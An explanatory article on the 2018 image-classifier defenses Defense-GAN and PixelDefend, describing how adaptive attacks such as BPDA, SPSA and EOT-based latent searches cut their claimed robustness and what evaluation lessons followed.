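# How Defense-GAN and PixelDefend failed under adaptive attacks

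## What did Defense-GAN and PixelDefend do, and what did they claim?

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend are two methods for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Both appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. Each method uses a generative model, a neural network trained to imitate a collection of images, to clean every image before it reaches the classifier. Researchers call this purification. Both papers reported high accuracy under attack, but attackers later broke both defenses, starting with Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

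### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to assign it a label, such as "7" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed barely visible changes that made the label wrong for every network and every image they tried. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, about half the images still got the right label after the researchers added enough noise to make the digits hard to read. Computed changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also transferred, meaning that they fooled other networks, including networks trained on different images.

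To compare attacks and defenses, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual ways of measuring that change. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. Colour images store each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, and a common ℓ∞ budget is 8 steps on that scale, about 3% of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The usual MNIST budget on this scale is much larger, at 0.3, but this is less extreme than it sounds because the digits are almost pure black and white.

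Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the defense. A black-box attacker has no access to their parameters, but can often submit images, record the labels, train a substitute network on them, and attack the substitute in the hope that the same attack works on the original. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) included the details of the defense in what a white-box attacker knows, while *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a slightly different definition, based on access to the classifier's weights.

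Most white-box attacks run the machinery of training in reverse. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of a loss function (a number that is large when the network is wrong) and adjusts the network's weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to make the loss larger. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

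x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and J the loss. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across many pixels. If a unit sums n weighted inputs, with weights of average size m, its output shifts by about ε·m·n when every input moves in the worst direction. In their example, GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, changed its prediction under an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

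A single large step is imprecise because the gradient at the starting image may point the wrong way a short distance on. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to stay within the ε budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, usually started from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many starting points and found that the loss on a given image reached nearly the same final value each time. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

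The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) turns the problem around. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimizing

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change and f is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The constant c sets how much weight the attack puts on fooling the classifier relative to staying close to the original, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that still succeeds.

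Researchers score a defense by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack and budget. Carlini and Wagner stressed that this figure is only an upper bound. A better attack can always lower it, and the bound may provide very little information if the test uses weak attacks.

When the two defenses appeared, their main rival was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as choosing the weights θ that minimize the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every change δ within the budget. With PGD as the attack, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The method requires retraining the classifier, and at the time it often protected poorly against attacks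 other than the one used in training.

### The hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the distribution

Purification rests on a different explanation of adversarial examples, which is that classifiers fail on inputs outside the distribution they learned from. Natural images make up a tiny, highly structured part of all possible pixel grids, and a classifier learns only from that part. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that networks do well on naturally occurring data and fail at points with low probability under the data distribution.

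Song and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions of the distribution that produced the training data, and that classifiers get them wrong mainly because they never trained on anything similar. They compared this to training a network on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers. If the hypothesis is right, a defender can fix the problem by moving each image back to a high-probability region before classifying it, without changing the classifier or knowing which attack to expect.

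Testing the hypothesis requires a way to put a number on how probable an image is. Song and colleagues used a PixelCNN, a model introduced by van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*. It treats an image as a sequence, read row by row from the top left, and splits the probability of the whole image into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

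Within each pixel, it predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities, one for each value the channel could take. Multiplying the probabilities of the values that occur in the image gives the likelihood of the whole image, which many other generative models cannot compute exactly.

Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked a separate classifier, a ResNet (a widely used type of deep network) with 92% accuracy on clean test images, with perturbations limited to ε = 8. The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower likelihoods to the attacked images than to clean ones, although its training had not involved the attacks or the ResNet.

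To turn likelihoods into a test, they ranked each new image X′ against the N training images X₁, …, X_N:

p-value = (1 + number of training images with likelihood no higher than that of X′) / (N + 1)

An image less likely than nearly all of the training set gets a p-value close to zero. The p-values of images from the training distribution should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of clean test images nearly did. The p-values of attacked images deviated most from an even spread under FGSM and BIM. They deviated less, but still clearly, under CW and DeepFool (another attack that seeks the nearest misclassified image), which make smaller changes to the image.

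This is decent evidence that the attacks of the time produced unusual images. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis as a whole, partly because being improbable is not enough to make an image fool a network. The paper's appendix includes results for random noise, which also pushes images off the distribution. Song and colleagues measured improbability in bits per dimension, where higher means less likely. They found that 9,874 of 10,000 images with random noise at ε = 8 scored above 4.5, compared with 175 of 10,000 clean ones. Yet the ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly.

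They answered that many networks happen to be robust to noise, but the data doesn't guarantee it. To show this, they built an artificial classifier that copies the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above that. By their calculation, it would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11% on noisy ones. The example shows that good performance on the distribution doesn't guarantee good performance off it, but it doesn't show that leaving the distribution causes ordinary adversarial errors.

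A second gap, which seems more important for a defense, is that the attacks in this experiment targeted only the classifier and did not try to keep the PixelCNN likelihood high. The results show where the adversarial examples found by those attacks lie, but others could exist in high-probability regions.

### How Defense-GAN works

Defense-GAN takes its generative model from the family of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short random vector z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator improves by making that harder. Samangouei and colleagues used a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, which trains more stably, and whose objective is

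min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

D learns to score real images higher than generated ones, and G learns to reduce that difference. Both are trained on the same clean images as the classifier, without the labels.

Once the generator is ready, Defense-GAN handles each incoming image x as follows.

1. It picks a random latent code z and measures the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖² between the image that z produces and the input.
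2. It changes z by gradient descent to shrink that distance, for L steps. The main experiments used L = 200.
3. It repeats the search from R different random starts, with R = 10 in the main experiments, and keeps the best code, z*.
4. It discards x and passes G(z*) to the classifier.

The procedure is an approximate projection that replaces the input with the nearest image the search can find among those the generator can produce. Samangouei and colleagues argued theoretically that clean images should survive this, because if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges, the expected distance between a real image and its nearest generated counterpart goes to zero. They hypothesized that adversarial changes would disappear, but had no similar argument for it.

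The restarts matter because the distance has many local minima where a search can get stuck. With 100 gradient steps, one MNIST classifier's accuracy on clean digits rose from 70% with a single start to 99.7% with 20.

Under a black-box FGSM attack with ε = 0.3, the same classifier's accuracy rose from 80% at 25 steps to 93% at 400, then fell to 91% at 1,600, while its accuracy on clean digits kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues explained that with too many steps, the reconstruction retains some of the adversarial noise. This somewhat undercuts the motivation for the defense, because it suggests that the generator can reproduce at least part of a perturbation when the search runs long enough.

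Defense-GAN works with any classifier, and in principle the classifier needs no retraining. Samangouei and colleagues trained some classifiers on the original images and others on the GAN's reconstructions, and got similar results from both in their black-box tests. The white-box figures in their main comparison come from classifiers trained on reconstructions.

### How PixelDefend works

PixelDefend also moves an image toward the training distribution, but it keeps the result close to the input. Given an image X, it looks for the image X* that solves

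maximize p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

where p is the PixelCNN likelihood and ε_defend is the defender's own budget. A small ε_defend may not reach far enough to undo the attack, and a large one may change what the picture shows. Song and colleagues chose values somewhat above the attacks they expected: 16 on CIFAR-10, where their main attack budget was 8.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly in reasonable time, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 separate values and each one affects the probabilities of those after it. A standard gradient-based optimizer did badly too, and from most starting points it ended with a less likely image than it began with. PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which settles one value at a time and never goes back:

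1. Start at the top-left pixel and go through the image row by row, taking red, green and blue in turn.
2. For the current value x, list the allowed replacements, from x − ε_defend to x + ε_defend, cut off at 0 and 255.
3. Run the PixelCNN on the image as purified so far, to get the probabilities of all 256 possible values at this position.
4. Write in the most probable value on the allowed list, and move on.

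If a red value is 120 and ε_defend is 16, PixelDefend chooses the most likely of the 33 values from 104 to 136. The PixelCNN then uses that choice to predict the green value and every value after it. This is similar to drawing a new image from the PixelCNN while staying close to the input image. PixelDefend processed about 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one GPU. The purified images were more probable than the attacked ones but less probable than clean images.

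Purifying every image has the drawback of changing clean images too. Song and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that leaves an image alone if its likelihood is above a threshold. They chose the threshold using validation data and the set of attacks under test, and acknowledged that this version is no longer strictly independent of the attack.

Defense-GAN can return only images within the generator's range, however far they are from the input, whereas PixelDefend can return any image within a fixed distance of the input. *PurSAMERE* (2026) similarly divides purification methods into those that project images onto a learned manifold, with Defense-GAN as its example, and those that move images toward higher density, which fits PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues nonetheless called the intuition behind the two defenses nearly identical. That intuition has lasted, and *NAPPure* (2025)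 still describes typical purification as moving images that have strayed from the data manifold back onto it, now mostly with diffusion models.

### The headline claims

Samangouei and colleagues reported that white-box attacks on MNIST did little damage to classifiers protected by Defense-GAN. Their classifier A, a small convolutional network, scored 99.7% on clean digits. With Defense-GAN, it scored 98.8% under both FGSM at ε = 0.3 and a version of FGSM that begins with a small random step, and 98.9% under CW with the ℓ2 distance. Without a defense, the same attacks cut its accuracy to between 14% and 22%. Across all four classifiers they tested, the lowest accuracy under a white-box attack with Defense-GAN was 91.6%.

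PixelDefend's best-known claim, stated in the abstract, is that it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10, a much harder dataset than MNIST. The strongest attack is whichever one in the experiment left the lowest accuracy, chosen separately for each defended system. The following results from Song and colleagues are all for ResNets at ε = 8.

| Training of the classifier | Purification | Clean images | Strongest attack tested |
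|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 92% | 0% |
| Ordinary | PixelDefend | 85% | 46% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | None | 91% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | PixelDefend | 88% | 69% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | Adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% |
| Adversarial, with BIM | None | 87% | 32% |

The jump from 32% to 70% compares two different classifiers. The 32% came from a network trained on BIM examples, which was the best result without PixelDefend, while the 70% came from a network trained on FGSM examples with the adaptive purifier in front of it. This is a fair comparison of the best available defenses, but it doesn't measure how much purification adds to a given network. The 32% baseline may also have been low, since Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training alone, with a different network and training recipe.

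The 46% claimed for PixelDefend comes from purification alone. The classifier is an ordinary ResNet that never trained on attacked images and fails completely under attack without the purifier, so any robustness must come from the purifier. The 70% claim adds adversarial training with FGSM, and the table suggests that the training and the purifier reinforced each other: FGSM training alone gave 0%, plain PixelDefend alone gave 46%, and together they gave 69%. The adaptive threshold added only the last percentage point. Song and colleagues guessed that purified images still carry some residue of the attack, which an adversarially trained network tolerates better. Athalye and colleagues tested the 46% claim because it isolates the new part of the system.

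## How were the two defenses broken?

Both defenses classify an image x by computing f(g(x)), where g is the purifier and f the classifier. The usual white-box attack needs the gradient of this expression with respect to x. PixelDefend sets thousands of pixel values one after another, and Defense-GAN runs hundreds of gradient steps, so computing the exact gradient requires backpropagating through a very long chain of computations. Song and colleagues tried this on PixelDefend by unrolling the purifier, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need the exact gradient.

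### BPDA: an approximate gradient is enough

By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) is the gradient of f at the point g(x), multiplied by the derivatives of g. Only the derivatives of g cause trouble. But a purifier should return something close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x, and a function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1. Athalye and colleagues therefore put 1 in place of the derivatives of g:

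∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker purifies the current image with the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses that gradient to adjust the unpurified image. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). More generally, the attacker can replace any step that is hard to differentiate with a differentiable function that roughly matches it, but only when computing gradients.

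For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, which the purifier rounds to the nearest 0.1. The classifier's score for the correct class is 0.55 − u, where u is the rounded value, and the label is correct as long as the score is positive. The pixel starts at x = 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.2. A tiny change to x leaves u the same, since 0.419 and 0.421 both round to 0.4, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack never changes the pixel. BPDA instead uses the slope of the classifier alone, which is −1, so it raises the pixel's value to lower the score. With steps of 0.05, the attack goes as follows.

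| Pixel value | After rounding | Score for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.57 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

After three steps, the classifier mislabels the input, and the attacker has used only 0.15 of the 0.2 budget. The second step doesn't change the score, but BPDA continues in the same direction and crosses the flat stretch.

With real classifiers, the slope changes from place to place and the approximation adds an error at every step. Athalye and colleagues noted that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack using exact gradients, and they ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 iterations. They also found that the attacker has to keep the real purifier in the forward computation. Replacing it there as well as in the backward computation was "completely ineffective" against PixelDefend. This makes sense because the attack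 then targets only the bare classifier, and PixelDefend had already done fairly well against such attacks.

### PixelDefend under BPDA

PixelDefend is close to an ideal target for BPDA. On CIFAR-10, it changes each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, which keeps it from altering what the picture shows. This limit also ensures that g(x) ≈ x, so the identity function is a good approximation of the purifier.

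Athalye and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier protected by PixelDefend, with the same limit on perturbation size as in the original tests (ε = 0.031, or 8/255). Accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%. The classifier, a wide ResNet, scored 95% on clean images, slightly better than the original network.

Athalye and colleagues attacked their own version of PixelDefend rather than the original system. They used PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN, because a trained copy was available, and converted its output into the 256 probabilities per value that PixelDefend needs. The original model could in principle have held up better. However, in the slides for their talk on the paper, they wrote that they had reproduced the original claims under the original, weaker attacks, and had shown their results to the researchers who created the defenses. If so, the low score comes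 from the new attack rather than from a faulty copy of the defense.

Athalye and colleagues also tested PixelDefend in front of a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training. The classifier alone scored 47% at this budget, and they found that adding PixelDefend gave no additional robustness. This is also indirect evidence against PixelDefend's headline figure of 70%. That figure came from combining PixelDefend with a network trained on FGSM examples, a system Athalye and colleagues did not report attacking. But that network scored 0% without PixelDefend, so PixelDefend would have to account for most of the 70%, even though it added nothing to a stronger network.

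### SPSA: a second attack, without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) reached nearly the same result with a different method. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, they attacked PixelDefend without computing any gradient through it. They were finishing their manuscript when Athalye and colleagues' paper came out.

Their method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), dates from 1992 and needs only the output of the defended classifier. The attacker draws a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value, adds a small multiple of the pattern to the image, subtracts the same multiple from it, and compares the two outputs:

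estimated gradient = v · (J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)) / 2δ

Here J is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and δ sets the size of the test change. Two runs of the defended classifier give an estimate for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. A single estimate is very noisy because the estimate for each value also includes the effects of changing all the others, but averaging over many patterns reduces the noise. The attacker then takes a step that lowers J, brings the image back within the budget if necessary, and repeats.

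Because δ is not infinitely small, SPSA works even where the true gradient is useless. In the rounding example, with δ = 0.05, the attacker compares 0.47, which rounds to 0.5, with 0.37, which rounds to 0.4. The scores are 0.05 and 0.15, so the estimated slope is (0.05 − 0.15) / 0.1 = −1, the same slope BPDA used.

SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to under 10% at ε = 8. The 75% is much higher than Song and colleagues' 46% because Uesato and colleagues used a different system and a different baseline test. Their purifier raises an image's likelihood by gradient descent instead of choosing one pixel value at a time. Song and colleagues had found that gradient methods failed at this, but Uesato and colleagues got them to work by using the smoother pixel probabilities of PixelCNN++. They measured the 75% on FGSM images computed against the undefended classifier and then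 passed through the defense. The choice of classifier can also matter a lot. In Song and colleagues' experiments, PixelDefend scored 46% under FGSM with a ResNet and 62% with a VGG network.

Each SPSA estimate requires purifying the image again, so the attack takes a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues warned that a longer search might find more adversarial examples. As a check, they also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network. It kept 51% accuracy, compared with 47% under an ordinary gradient attack, so SPSA doesn't break every defense. Two teams, using different purifiers and different attacks, both reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10%, so the result is unlikely to depend on the details of either team's copy.

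The same paper also tested the hypothesis behind PixelDefend, that adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions. Uesato and colleagues first confirmed that a PixelCNN could detect 99.7% of ordinary attacked images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Then they changed the attack's objective, so that it sought images that were both misclassified and likely:

minimize J(x) + λ · (−log p(x))

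where p is the PixelCNN likelihood and λ sets how much likelihood matters. With the same threshold, the detector now caught none of the attacked images. They were even more likely, according to the PixelCNN, than the clean images they came from. The earlier evidence for the hypothesis therefore seems to reflect what the attacks of the time were looking for. Nothing in those attacks rewarded high likelihood, and once an attack did, it found adversarial examples in high-probability regions without much trouble.

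### Defense-GAN: adversarial images from the generator itself

Defense-GAN was harder to break than PixelDefend, and the first attack on it succeeded only in theory. The attack used a technique that Athalye and colleagues called reparameterization, which requires a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then search over z instead of over images. For any image h(z), the defended classifier outputs f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the purifier has no effect.

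For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice for h is the generator G. A perfect projection would return any generated image unchanged. The attacker therefore looks for a latent code z that minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where the first term keeps the generated image close to the real one and ℓ is low when the classifier gets it wrong. The search begins at the latent code whose image is nearest to x. Each step passes a gradient through the generator only once, so nothing vanishes. With 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, the attack succeeded on every image.

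Athalye and colleagues reported distortion as the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the number of pixels, which is 784 for MNIST. Fooling the undefended classifier took a mean distortion of 0.0019, a length of about 1.45, while fooling it with generated images took 0.0027, a length of about 2.1. Even against a flawless Defense-GAN, attackers would therefore have needed changes less than one and a half times as large. The generator's range itself contains adversarial images close to real digits, although Samangouei and colleagues had hoped that projecting onto it would remove adversarial changes.

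The attack failed against Defense-GAN as implemented. The defense's search is only approximate and usually ends at a slightly different image from the one the attacker supplied. This small shift apparently restored the correct label for many of the adversarial images, so some of Defense-GAN's robustness came from errors in its search.

Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, as they had against PixelDefend, with a penalty on the perturbation's ℓ2 length. This reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, at distortions of up to 0.0051. They did not explain why BPDA did so much worse than it had against PixelDefend. One likely reason is that Defense-GAN doesn't limit how far the output can be from the input, so treating the defense as if it returned the input unchanged is a less accurate approximation than it is for PixelDefend. Defense-GAN's random starts also mean that the same input can produce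 different outputs.

### From 55% to 3%

Carlini presented the work at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Near the end of the slides, Athalye and colleagues suggested two defenses for others to attack. They had not managed to break Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at all, and they had broken Defense-GAN on MNIST "only partially".

A year later, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues broke Defense-GAN almost completely in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2019). Like the earlier attempt, their attack searched over latent codes. The earlier attempt had failed because the defense shifts the attacker's image slightly, so they looked for images that stay misclassified after small shifts in any direction.

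To find one, they adapted Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a technique that Athalye, Ilyas and others had developed in 2017. EOT is for systems that change their input at random before classifying it. The attacker attacks the average result over many random changes t, which is straightforward because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

Jalal and colleagues did not simulate Defense-GAN's actual search, which would have been slow and hard to differentiate. They added random noise to the generated image as a rough imitation of the search's errors, and solved

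maximize over z: E[L(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖)] subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. τ is random noise rescaled to length σ. The attack works in four stages.

1. Find the latent code whose image is closest to the real image x, and start there.
2. At each step, add 100 different samples of noise to the generated image, and change z to raise the total of L over all of them.
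3. After each step, adjust a penalty on distance, which grows while the image is too far from x and shrinks when it is close enough.
4. Repeat the whole search several times and keep the result with the highest average L.

With σ = 0.5, Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images fell to 3%. In this test, Jalal and colleagues ran the defense with the same settings as Athalye and colleagues, who had run its search for 20,000 steps from 20 random starts. The original defense used only 200 steps from 10 starts. Samangouei and colleagues had found that very long searches reproduce some of the adversarial noise, so the 2018 attack may have been tested against a weaker version of the defense.

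Jalal and colleagues therefore also attacked Defense-GAN with its original settings. The shorter search varies more from one run to the next, so they tried six larger values of the noise level σ for each image, from 1 to 3.5. Accuracy fell to 5%. Trying several noise levels against a randomized defense gives the attacker extra chances to succeed by luck, which may have lowered that figure slightly. The 3% result used a single noise level, so it doesn't have this problem.

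### Was the test of Defense-GAN fair?

The distortion limit of 0.0051 looks tiny mostly because of the division by 784. The table converts the main figures back to ordinary ℓ2 lengths, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change to an MNIST image | Divided by 784 | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean needed to fool the undefended classifier | 0.0019 | 1.45 |
| A common ℓ2 budget for MNIST | 0.0019 | 1.5 |
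| Mean needed when using generated images | 0.0027 | 2.1 |
| Limit for the 55%, 3% and 5% results | 0.0051 | 4.0 |
| Most that FGSM can use at ε = 0.3 | 0.0107 | 8.4 |

A change of length 4.0 can turn 16 pixels from black to white, or shift every pixel by 0.14. It is more than two and a half times the limit of 1.5 that Jalal and colleagues used in the same paper to compare adversarially trained classifiers. They also called 0.0051 the average distortion in the 2018 attack, whereas Athalye and colleagues had called it the maximum. If it was the average, the 2019 attack did better under a stricter limit.

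The budget of 4.0 seems fair for testing what Samangouei and colleagues claimed. Their FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 moved all 784 pixels by 0.3, so its ℓ2 length could reach 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The comparison is loose, because an ℓ2 attack may change a few pixels by much more than 0.3. But they also claimed robustness to a Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack without stating any limit on its length, so that claim covers an attack of length 4.0. Athalye and colleagues also assumed an attacker with less information in one respect. Their attacker knew only how the defense draws the random starting points of its search, while Samangouei and colleagues gave theirs the points themselves.

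The budget is less suitable for judging how well Defense-GAN protects against small changes. Samangouei and colleagues wrote that a good measure of an attack is its performance at low ε, and that large changes can make an image's class hard for people to see. Large budgets are a particular problem for latent-code searches because the generator produces realistic digits. Some of the generated images may have changed enough from a 4 to look like a real 9, which would make the classifier's new label reasonable. Jalal and colleagues noticed something similar in a related attack on photographs of faces, where the images it found often had features of both classes. The 3% figure counts every changed label as a success for the attacker, so it doesn't separate such cases from true errors.

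None of these attacks tested Defense-GAN at a length of 1.5, so its accuracy there is uncertain. The generated images from the first attack give a rough idea of how an ideal version would do. If the mean distortion needed is 2.1, a budget of 2.5 would probably defeat the ideal version on most images. Jalal and colleagues found that a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 76% accuracy at that budget. The real Defense-GAN might do better than the ideal one at small budgets, because its search errors also disrupt attacks that don't allow for them.

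## Why did the original tests miss the weakness, and what rules followed?

Both teams considered attackers who target the purifier and the classifier together, and both argued that such an end-to-end attack would be hard, mostly because useful gradients are difficult to compute. A system can still have adversarial examples when its gradients are hard to compute.

### The arguments against end-to-end attacks

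Samangouei and colleagues made their argument in an appendix. Defense-GAN updates its latent code L times, and each update has the form

z_{t+1} = z_t − η_t ∇_z ‖G(z_t) − x‖²

where η_t is the step size. An attacker who wants to know how the final code depends on the image x has to differentiate every update, and each one depends on the update before it:

dz_{t+1}/dx = (I − η_t H_t) · dz_t/dx + 2η_t J_tᵀ

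Here I is the identity matrix, J_t contains the generator's first derivatives at z_t, and H_t contains the second derivatives of the squared distance. After 200 updates, the result contains products of up to 199 matrices. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the computation becomes increasingly prohibitive as L grows.

Computing the gradient takes less work than this suggests, because backpropagation never forms the full matrices. A backward pass through a loop takes only a few times as long as running the loop forward, although it needs more memory as L grows. Defense-GAN's search took about 0.7 seconds per image at the main settings, so one gradient might take a few seconds, which makes a large attack slow but possible. The more serious problem for the attacker is that a product of many matrices often shrinks toward zero or blows up, which makes the gradient useless even when there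 is enough time and memory to compute it.

Song and colleagues ran into this problem when they unrolled PixelDefend into one very deep network and ran BIM on it. The attack took about 10 hours for 100 images and left them unchanged, so it tested the defense only on clean images. A long chain of steps can shrink a gradient until it is rounded to zero. If each step shrinks it by a tenth, less than a billionth remains after 200 steps. After 3,072 steps, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, about 10⁻¹⁴¹ remains, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient would have moved the pixels by a full step. The unchanged images therefore suggest that the computed gradient was exactly zero.

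Song and colleagues instead treated the failure as one of three pieces of evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find. Another was that a standard optimizer had failed to raise an image's likelihood under the PixelCNN, which they thought would make gradient-based attacks especially difficult. But an attacker only needs to find an input that the defender's own procedure turns into a misclassified image, which doesn't require solving the defender's optimization problem. The optimizer's failure was also weak evidence that the problem itself was hard, since Uesato and colleagues later got gradient descent to work by using smoother pixel probabilities.

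They also argued that the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, so the direction that makes an image more likely has little to do with the direction that makes the classifier wrong. They expected this to make it harder to fool both models. However, unrelated goals are usually compatible in a space with 3,072 dimensions. If a is the direction that raises the likelihood fastest and b is the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest, a small step along a + b changes the likelihood in proportion to

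a · (a + b) = ‖a‖² + a · b

When the directions are unrelated, a · b is close to zero, so the step still raises both the likelihood and the loss. The attacker would have trouble only if the two directions were strongly opposed. Uesato and colleagues searched for images that were both likely and misclassified, and their results confirmed that the directions are not strongly opposed.

Since the end-to-end attack had failed, PixelDefend's main results came from weaker attacks. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that these were transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial images for the undefended classifier and then passes them through the defense. Song and colleagues called them white-box because their definition required access to the classifier's weights but no knowledge of the purifier. The 46% and 70% figures therefore describe an attacker who ignores PixelDefend.

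Such a test can mislead even when the gradients are good. Uesato and colleagues examined a denoising network that had won a 2017 competition for defenses. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) notes that the denoiser is differentiable and involves no randomness. The defense kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, when the attack ignored the denoiser. An ordinary gradient attack through the denoiser and classifier together reduced this to 0%.

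Song and colleagues, who did not claim to have settled the matter, promised to release their code and invited attacks on it. Athalye and colleagues later thanked Yang Song, PixelDefend's lead author, for discussing the defenses with them, but neither defense paper replies to the attacks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients and five warning signs

Researchers already used the term "gradient masking" for any model that lacks useful gradients, including models that learn during training to mislead an attack. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defense's design makes the lack of useful gradients unavoidable, and they divided these cases into three kinds.

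- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense uses operations such as rounding or suffers from numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run, because the defense uses randomness when it classifies an image.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, where the output of each step is the input of the next.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" classifies both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN as defenses with vanishing or exploding gradients, though each also hinders gradient-based attacks in a second way. PixelDefend picks the most probable value for each pixel, which resembles rounding, and Defense-GAN starts its searches at random.

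Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an evaluation has this problem, while cautioning that the list may not cover every case.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack that does worse is probably stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
3. Attacks with no limit on distortion fail on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
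4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

### The signs in the published tables

Several of these signs were visible in the original papers. Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN against white-box and black-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, but reported the results in separate tables. The following accuracies for classifier A come from both tables. The ranges cover the two substitute networks the black-box attacker used. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing.

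| Dataset | Defense | White-box FGSM | Black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 21.7% | 54.3–63.4% |
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% |
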